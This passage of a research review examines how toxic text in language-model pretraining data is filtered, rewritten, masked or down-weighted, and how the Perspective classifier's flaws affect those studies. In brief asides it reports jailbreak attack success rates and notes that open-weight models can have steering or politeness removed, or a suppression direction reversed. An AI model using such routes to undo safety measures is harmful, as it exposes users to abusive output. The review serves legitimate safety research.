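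The classifier behind the score learned from human-labelled comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts*). The labels do not quite fit the definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, because the labelling scheme accepted either (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*).

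Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the text as toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6. Gehman and colleagues treat the scores as likelihoods because Jigsaw calibrated them. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a set of texts that was half toxic, a proportion very different from the web's.

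The objection matters in practice because the corrected probability that a text is toxic can be far below its score. If *s* is the score and *p* is the true share of toxic text in a corpus, the corrected probability is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)). In a corpus where 3% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 22%, and a score of 0.5 to 3%. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that Perspective's scores were exactly right on the balanced set and that web pages resemble comments.

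Perspective also scores each text without its context, so the slur in the council-meeting report gets much the same score whether a reporter quotes it or a reader posts it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Its accuracy also varies by language. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

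### One score as label, filter and grade

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to build RealToxicityPrompts, the test that both groups later used. They scored sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of pages linked from Reddit, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and continues it 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. A common measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

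Requiring that none of 25 continuations be toxic is a strict standard. GPT-3, OpenAI's best model in 2020, produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts. If all prompts carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per continuation would produce this result, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5.

The researchers also ran a small, early version of the later experiments. They took GPT-2, which produced a toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts, and trained it further on about 150,000 web documents. The figure fell to 23% when the documents were non-toxic and rose to 77% when they were toxic. Blocking GPT-2 from writing any word on the C4 list lowered the figure only from 48% to 43%.

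To check Perspective's scores, three of the researchers rated 100 web documents, and their ratings agreed with Perspective's on 88% of them. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was thus less reliable on model output, which is what it scores in the test.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and found 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. When a study uses Perspective for both, its evaluation can't reveal the filter's mistakes. For example, Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English, so a filter that relies on it removes much of that dialect, and the resulting model writes less of it. Perspective then rates the model as less toxic, even if it is no less insulting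 than a model trained on unfiltered text. Veiled hatred that Perspective scores low stays in the training text, and Perspective scores it low again in the model's output.

### Filtering at five thresholds

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of filtering training data from the start. They used C4 without its word-list filter, and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources that include books, court filings and scientific papers. The main models had 1.5 billion parameters. In separate runs, the researchers removed documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tested the C4 word list and an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so stricter filters reduced the variety of text but not the amount of training.

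The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4. Toxic generation is the average change on the toxic and the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts (counted separately) and on a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. For toxicity recognition, the researchers trained each model further on labelled collections of hateful and offensive statements, then tested how well it classified new ones. Question answering covers more than two dozen datasets on subjects from biomedicine to common sense.

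| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
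| Any with a word on the C4 list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus. It reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 41.8% to 19.8%. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, so a model trained on very little toxic text still often continued it. The word list did about as well as the 0.7 threshold but removed about 50% more text. Perspective also graded the output, which may explain part of the classifier's advantage.

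Most of the recognition losses are too small to rely on. Longpre and colleagues report the unfiltered C4 model's scores twice. The two averages are almost the same, but on one of the four recognition tests the scores are 91.2 and 93.1. The inverse filter scored 93.2 on that test, which is two points above the first score and almost equal to the second. The drop at the 0.3 threshold is harder to dismiss, because the score on the most difficult test fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

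Question answering may have declined because toxic documents contain useful knowledge, or because filtering left the model with less varied text. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the removal of toxic and non-toxic text in very small models. Removing all toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, made the model less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences caused the same loss of capability without the same fall in bias. At that scale, the loss of capability therefore came from removing text, whether toxic or not.

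Losing text cannot fully explain the effects of toxicity filtering in the larger experiment, because quality filters removed as much text or more and still improved performance. Longpre and colleagues filtered for quality with a classifier from Google's PaLM and GLaM models that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. It removed between 9% and 54% of C4. Question answering improved by 0.7% to 2.5%, but toxic generation also rose by 7% to 11%.

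Books may explain some of this, because those in the Pile scored high on quality but also on profanity, toxicity and sexual content. Removing books from the training data reduced toxic generation by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia increased it by 4.2%. The result also fits the benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in which quality filters kept a larger share of toxic sentences than of sentences overall. However, when Longpre and colleagues removed the highest-quality text instead, toxic generation rose by 9.7%, so a simple link between quality and toxicity doesn't explain all the results. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the largest rise is about 6% instead of 11% when measured against the other published scores for the unfiltered model.

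Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain various kinds of PII. A toxicity filter would therefore also have removed some personal data from the Pile. They found no such link in C4.

They concluded that developers should protect a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and deal with toxic output later. That advice only works if later training can deal with toxic output, and Li and colleagues tested whether it can.

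### Why a model might need toxic examples

Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on plenty of toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly, making toxicity easier to suppress. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap.

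The researchers call the largest such overlap a concept's entanglement. Each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, and its entanglement is the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*. The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as at least one of them.

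If a model represents toxicity, medicine and law as directions spread evenly in a two-dimensional space, the lines along them meet at 60° and each pair has an overlap of 0.5. Pushing an activation two units away from toxicity then also shifts it one unit along each of the other two lines, so an attempt to make the model polite can damage its medical answers.

If toxicity points straight up, with medicine 10° above the horizontal and law 10° below it, the entanglement of toxicity drops to 0.17, and the same push shifts medicine and law by only 0.35 each. But medicine and law now overlap by 0.94, so the model may confuse them.

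Li and colleagues looked for this effect in a tiny model that represented twelve sequences of symbols in four dimensions. With twelve directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least 0.43, and the typical entanglement was about 0.8. Sequences that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the others, but the gap closed as the researchers added examples. C4 contains little toxic text, so the direction for toxicity might also be more entangled than others.

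### Adding 4chan posts to C4

For a more realistic test, they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

Next they examined the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each head they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate toxic from harmless text with one flat boundary. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than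 for the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, and the next step used only the best heads.

In that step, called steering, the researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote, at a strength of 4, 8 or 12. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the outputs with Perspective. The table shows these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Its last column gives the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting words.

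| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

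Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model on both tests. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both, at almost the same loss. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

The strong steering that produced the lowest scores, 2.6 and 7.1, also made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.60 to 3.23, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 13.5 to 25.3. It is fairer to compare models with a similar loss, such as the C4 model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering. Of these two, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which may be why the 4chan model does better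 on that benchmark.

Before steering, the added 4chan posts had little effect on the model's general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.1% with 10%, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all four models did poorly, and the differences between them may be noise. The average over eight other tests stayed between 0.51 and 0.52. For steered models, Li and colleagues report only the loss.

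### Whether the result would hold in a real product

Developers mostly make chatbots polite through post-training rather than by steering their activations, so Li and colleagues also tested two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, gained little from the 4chan text. The ToxiGen score was 39.3 without it and 37.6 with 10%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, gained much more.

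| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

These figures support the hypothesis better than the steering results do, because toxicity fell on both tests while the loss hardly changed. Even a plain instruction to be respectful lowered the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8, whereas the C4 model's score stayed at about 31.

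A test of resistance to jailbreaks was less convincing. It used an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. A gap of that size could easily be chance, and strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model's language more.

4chan is a poor substitute for the toxic text that a filter finds on the web. Its posts come from a single board with its own slang and running jokes, so a model may learn "sounds like 4chan" as one feature that is easy to subtract. Toxic web text is more varied and also includes crime novels, sports forums and reader comments on newspaper articles.

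The experiment also started from C4, which had already been filtered with a word list, so it compares a corpus with very little toxic text to one with a lot. Developers instead have to choose between a filtered and an unfiltered crawl. If 2% to 4% of pages are toxic, as Mendu and colleagues estimated, an unfiltered crawl may already contain enough toxic text for a model to learn the concept. The DPO scores do show a benefit at 5%, the smallest share that Li and colleagues tried, but they can't show what happens at 2%.

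The result may also not hold for larger models. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens, against 26 billion at most in this experiment. They also have many more dimensions in which to represent concepts separately, so toxicity might be distinct enough in them even if it is rare in the training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the effect of filtering low-quality text can change with scale. With little computing power, unfiltered web text made models worse, but large models that trained for long enough benefited from it. That study did not examine toxicity, so it shows only that results from a billion-parameter model can fail to predict those from a large one.

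Open-weight models also carry a practical risk, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering or remove the politeness with further training. They would then have the more toxic of the two base models.

### Why filtering works better against technical knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but they removed a different kind of text. They deleted documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The models also resisted relearning it through as many as 10,000 steps of further training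 on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training.

The team then investigated why the same approach had failed against toxic text by testing models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. The filtered models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting harmful further training, and prompts containing a few bad examples could still make them produce harmful output.

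O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. A precise fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never trained on them can't work it out. A model doesn't need any such fact to be insulting. It can pick up contempt from novels, the names of groups from an encyclopedia and the form of an insult from almost anywhere, and no filter could remove all of that. On this view, the idea that a model must know toxic text to avoid it holds for propensities but not for knowledge.

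They present this as speculation, and the results from Longpre and colleagues show that it needs care. Filtering halved the toxic output of models that had received no other treatment, but it offered much less protection when the prompt was already toxic. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar limit, because their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This limit matters more for toxicity, since anyone can write a toxic prompt but expert knowledge of pathogens is hard to get.

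In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data token by token instead of page by page, and found that this worked better as models grew. For their largest models, the filter slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. They could still align the filtered models in that domain, so a model does not always need to know a subject well before developers can teach it how to behave there. It is still unclear whether this is also true of toxicity, because medicine counts as knowledge in the distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw.

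### What depends on Perspective, which closes on 31 December

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to score new text with it or check an old score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and offers no direct help with moving to another.

Old scores were already hard to check because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, which moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd on the main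 toxicity measure. For one method of reducing toxicity, the average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication.

The retraining of Perspective mainly makes comparisons between studies unreliable. It probably had little effect on the differences between Longpre and colleagues' own models, because they did most of their scoring within a short period. The bigger problem for their study is circularity, since they used Perspective both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output. The table shows which results depend on this circular use.

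| Result | What selected the text | What measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filters reduce toxic generation (Longpre and colleagues) | Perspective | Perspective |
| Toxicity filters weaken recognition and question answering (Longpre and colleagues) | Perspective | Labelled test sets |
| Quality filters increase toxic generation (Longpre and colleagues) | Quality classifier | Perspective |
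| 4chan text makes toxicity easier to detect inside the model (Li and colleagues) | Source website | Human ratings |
| 4chan text makes steering and DPO more effective (Li and colleagues) | Source website | Perspective |
| Filtered models resist relearning biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | Blocklist and classifier | Multiple-choice questions |

Only the first result is fully circular. Toxic generation probably did fall, because GPT-2 also changed as expected after further training, but some of the measured halving may reflect less swearing or dialect rather than less abuse. The main claim by Li and colleagues avoids the circularity because they chose the added text by website. It still relies on Perspective to judge machine-written text, on which Gehman and colleagues found the tool less reliable.

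Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective. The archive can't be used to score a new model's output, so anyone who repeats these experiments in 2027 will need a different classifier. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released.

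## Rewriting or down-weighting toxic passages instead of deleting pages

If a council-meeting report contains one slur, developers can keep the report and treat only the passage with the slur. They can reword the abuse before training, or leave the words in place and change what the model learns from them.

### A rewriter and a model trained on abuse

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriting pipeline presented in July at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives a toxic text and an instruction to make it acceptable. To keep it from copying the abuse, the researchers run a smaller model beside it, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained further on hateful statements. A word is probably toxic if the smaller model gives it a much higher probability than the larger one does.

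A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The pipeline measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities and calculates

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

If the models agree, α is 0, and it rises towards 1 as they diverge. The pipeline then looks at the tokens that the small model favours more than the larger one does, and picks the *k* tokens with the widest gaps. Here *k* is α times the size of the vocabulary, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. For each chosen token *w*, the larger model's score *s*(*w*) drops to

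*s*′(*w*) = *s*(*w*) − α |*z*(*w*)|,

where *z*(*w*) is the small model's score. Without the absolute value, a negative *z* would raise the token's score. All other tokens keep their scores.

Suppose a reader's comment says "The mayor is stupid to close the library". The larger model has written "The mayor is" and has only three words to choose from, with these invented scores:

| Next word | Larger model | Small model | Larger model, adjusted |
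|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 3.0 (59%) | 4.0 (93%) | 2.1 (37%) |
| mistaken | 2.5 (36%) | 1.0 (5%) | 2.5 (55%) |
| late | 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 (3%) | 0.5 (7%) |

One measure of distance is half the sum of the differences in probability, which here gives δ = 0.33 and α = 0.22. Only "stupid" is more probable under the small model, so that word's score falls by 0.22 × 4.0, or about 0.9, which makes "mistaken" the most likely word.

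The pipeline generates 18 versions of each text, three at each of six levels of randomness. The Detoxify classifier gives each version a toxicity score *t*, and another model measures how similar it is in meaning to the original, *m*. The pipeline selects the version with the highest value of 0.5(1 − *t*) + 0.5*m*. For example, if the version "The mayor is mistaken to close the library" had a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.90, it would score 0.94. An unchanged copy of the original with a toxicity of 0.90 and a similarity of 1 would score 0.55.

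### Six models after training on the rewrites

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 640 rewritten texts. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each ToxiGen statement. The table gives the share of prompts for which Detoxify gave at least one continuation a toxicity score above 0.5. The rewritten texts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, so prompts about disability test whether the effect carries over to a new subject. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

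| Model | Toxic, covered subjects | Toxic, disability | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 40% → 19% | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 55% → 18% | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 84% → 19% | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 56% → 15% | 39.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% → 20% | 41% → 25% | 49.4% → 46.4% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 55% → 20% | 54% → 24% | 47.2% → 44.2% |

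GPT2-XL's score fell from 0.54 untreated to 0.18. The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.42, which is the score of the best rival methods. The models' writing got worse. The perplexity of Falcon-7B's continuations rose from 10.7 to 25.0, and the variety of word pairs in GPT2-XL's output fell by half.

For some models, the new decoding method added little. Rewrites made with the instruction alone brought OPT-6.7B down to 19% and Falcon-7B to 18%. An older form of contrastive decoding, which adjusts every plausible token and rules out the rest, brought LLaMA2-7B to 15%. That was slightly better than the new method, and it also gave more fluent output and a higher MMLU score. GPT2-XL did need the new method, scoring 26% with it and 48% without it when each text was rewritten once.

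Shao and colleagues say their method removes toxicity at its source, the dataset, but they didn't pretrain any model on rewritten text. They took six models that had already learned from ordinary web pages and briefly trained them on 640 polite texts, which is closer to post-training.

The evaluation is also circular, like the filtering experiments that relied on Perspective, because Detoxify both chose the rewrites and graded the models. In one check that did not use Detoxify, the frequency of 50 word stems typical of the original hateful texts fell by 40% in GPT2-XL's output. But the stems include "gay", "black" and "jews", so part of the drop may come from the model mentioning these groups less.

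### Rephrasing with an explanation

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on rewritten text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations between parent and child, with explanations of why the topic is sensitive. They turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned the dialogues into short moral lessons.

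They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave them all the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Even such harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning, and their average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests | General ability |
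|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rephrased pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | – |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it, which fits the earlier finding that some toxic text makes a model easier to control. However, their filter gives a page a score of 1 for a mild swear word such as "damn" and 2 for a brief mention of politics or religion, so the "safe" corpus excluded far more than abuse. The five-point difference between the two training runs may also be partly due to chance. The result is a good reason to doubt very strict filters, but it provides little evidence about a filter that removes only the worst 3% of pages.

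The other rows are more impressive, but they measure compliance with harmful requests, not insults. Some of the gain may also come from the earlier safety training of Llama 3.1, which wrote the new text. Compliance fell to about 8% when the researchers added two steps. They inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining, and when the finished model wrote an answer, they discarded the continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

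Maini and colleagues also argue that training only on safe pages risks losing factual knowledge, but their scores hardly support this. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was 35.2% with unfiltered text and 34.6% with only the safest pages. It fell to 33.0% when they added rephrased pages.

Some of the same researchers later tested when in pretraining such measures should begin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that models often resisted best when they first trained on safe text alone for 20% to 60% of the tokens. Starting the measures immediately worked better for models that also steer away from unsafe text while generating.

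### What rewriting loses and costs

Shao and colleagues published five rewrites, and several change the meaning. A misspelled, obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", the opposite of what the writer meant. A wish to stab a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly". A sentence that used a slur to say Jews are in charge became "the Jews have taken control".

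The last example is probably the most harmful as training text. The rewrite keeps the conspiracy theory but removes the slur that would have led a reader or a word-list filter to flag it. A model trained on the new sentence learns the accusation in respectable language and doesn't learn that people who make it often use that slur. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lose sarcasm, tone and emotional force, and that they relied mainly on automatic measures of quality.

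Quoted speech is harder to rewrite. If the pipeline replaced the slur in the council-meeting report with a polite word, the article would misquote the resident and no longer explain why anyone was upset. A rewriter could describe the insult without repeating it, as many newspapers do, but neither pipeline has a special rule for quotations.

Rewriting can also remove historical detail. One page in the corpus that Maini and colleagues used described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such cards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of "some people hanging from trees". The opening of the conversation omits the city, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds trees, which the original does not mention.

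A gentler policy is to rewrite only the most toxic texts and add a content warning to mildly toxic ones. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) do this in *Toxicity of the Commons* with public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. In one set of old newspapers, they found that "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal, so rewriting text because of that word would have damaged the record without removing anything toxic.

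Rewriting toxic passages would add little to the computation needed to train a large model. Writing 18 versions with models of 3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token of toxic text. If 3% of a ten-trillion-token corpus needed rewriting, the total would be about 4 × 10²² operations. That is some thirteen times what a classifier like HarmFormer needs to check the whole corpus, but less than 1% of the roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on it. This estimate assumes that a small classifier finds the toxic passages first. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that Celadon, a classifier trained by Arnett and colleagues, processes 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama 3.1 8B.

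### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) leaves the text as it is and changes the training. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a training example contributed to a particular output. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take too much computation. Influence functions approximate it from gradients, which show how a model's weights would have to change to make a given text more likely.

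For each token in the training text, IF-GUIDE computes

influence = (*g*_toxic − *g*_harmless)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_token.

The first two gradients are averages over toxic and harmless examples from RealToxicityPrompts, and the third is for the token itself. The matrix *H* describes how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights. A token gets a high score if learning it would move the model towards toxic text and away from harmless text. Subtracting the harmless average keeps commas and words such as "the" from scoring highly too.

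The method selects tokens from the top 1% of scores, along with their immediate neighbours, up to a limit of 2% of the corpus. It favours documents with many high-scoring tokens. In training, the model earns credit as usual for predicting ordinary tokens but pays a penalty for giving the selected ones a high probability:

loss = −Σ log *p*(ordinary tokens) + Σ log *p*(selected tokens).

The penalty was necessary. When Coalson and colleagues only deleted documents, using standard influence scores, removing up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut toxicity by a third and raised perplexity by 21%.

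They trained several models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and compared IF-GUIDE with four other methods. The word filter used the same Shutterstock list as C4. The toxicity filter removed text that Detoxify scored above 0.25, and DPO trained the finished model to prefer harmless answers. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a second model to steer each word as the first model writes. These are the results for Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters:

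| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Word filter | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| RAD | 13.8% | – |
| IF-GUIDE | 6.5% | 22.2 |
| IF-GUIDE and DPO | 4.8% | 22.6 |
| IF-GUIDE and RAD | 2.0% | – |

The 10- to 30-fold reduction in toxicity that Coalson and colleagues report requires combining IF-GUIDE with an existing method, chiefly RAD. That combination cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of 21 to 33, depending on the model. IF-GUIDE alone cut that share by a factor of 7 to 10, and the average worst toxicity score by a factor of 4 to 5.5. Someone running an open-weight model can easily leave out RAD, as they can steering.

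These factors also depend on the classifier used for scoring. The researchers used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples that guided IF-GUIDE and to score the results. When they scored Pythia-1B's output with a different classifier, trained to detect veiled hostility, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 56.3% to 23.0%, a factor of 2.4 instead of 9. Using Detoxify for both steps doesn't explain the whole difference, because the second classifier looks for a subtler kind of toxicity. IF-GUIDE did better than the other methods under both classifiers.

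Perplexity rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, a considerable loss of fluency. Coalson and colleagues expect the loss to shrink with more training data. When they applied the penalty while fine-tuning already trained models, the loss nearly vanished, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell by a factor of 4 to 8.

They also conclude that their models avoid toxic concepts entirely, but one of their tests suggests otherwise. They found a direction in Pythia-1B's activations that seems to suppress toxic output, and when they pushed the activations the opposite way, all 1,000 prompts led to toxic continuations. The model had apparently learned to suppress toxic text, and someone with access to the weights might be able to undo this suppression.

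### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford built a filter to remove medical knowledge, a capability, rather than toxicity. They filtered single tokens because a page about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about *E. coli*, and deleting the whole page to remove that sentence wastes the rest. A small classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

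They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model can read a marked token but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model never sees the original. Removal slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in their largest models, while deleting whole documents slowed it only about 30-fold.

After the same refusal training, models trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford doubt that this would carry over to toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it never trained on. Toxic sentences mostly use words that also occur in harmless ones, so the model would have to recognise how the words are used, and it probably needs examples to do that.

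Loss masking can supply those examples. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used it on OLMo 1B, replacing about 5% of the last four billion pretraining tokens with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. The model received the full posts as input but was trained to predict only the harmless sentences. Training on a harmless reply to an insult can still teach the model to understand the insult, because understanding it helps predict the reply.

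The resulting model recognised toxic comments better than one trained normally on the same posts, and it wrote much less toxic text. A model trained only on the harmless sentences from Reddit got no better at recognising toxicity, so the gain came from training on the toxic ones. The evaluation is less circular than the others because a fastText classifier selected the toxic sentences, while Perspective graded the output and recognition was tested on labelled comments.

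This method would leave the quotation in the council-meeting report as the reporter wrote it. The model could learn from the next sentence that the slur caused offence, without learning to produce the slur. Wang and colleagues have tested the method only on a one-billion-parameter model and only at the end of pretraining. It also depends on a classifier to find the right words, and if the classifier marks a sentence wrongly, the model reads that sentence but doesn't learn to write it.

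## IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity in corpora, prompts and outputs

Deleting, rewriting and masking toxic text all depend on a classifier that can find it. IBM's classifier is called the HAP detector, after hate, abuse and profanity. IBM runs it over the training text for its Granite language models, and over the prompts and answers on watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. IBM researchers also describe using it to reward a model during training and to choose between candidate sentences.

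In Jonker and Gomstyn's *Purifying AI*, IBM defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards people because of attributes such as race, religion or disability. It defines abusive language as rude or hurtful language meant to bully or demean, and profanity as swear words, insults and sexually explicit language. The detector gives a single score for all three, so a customer's swearing about a broken printer can score as high as a call for violence against a religious group.

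### How the detector scores a sentence

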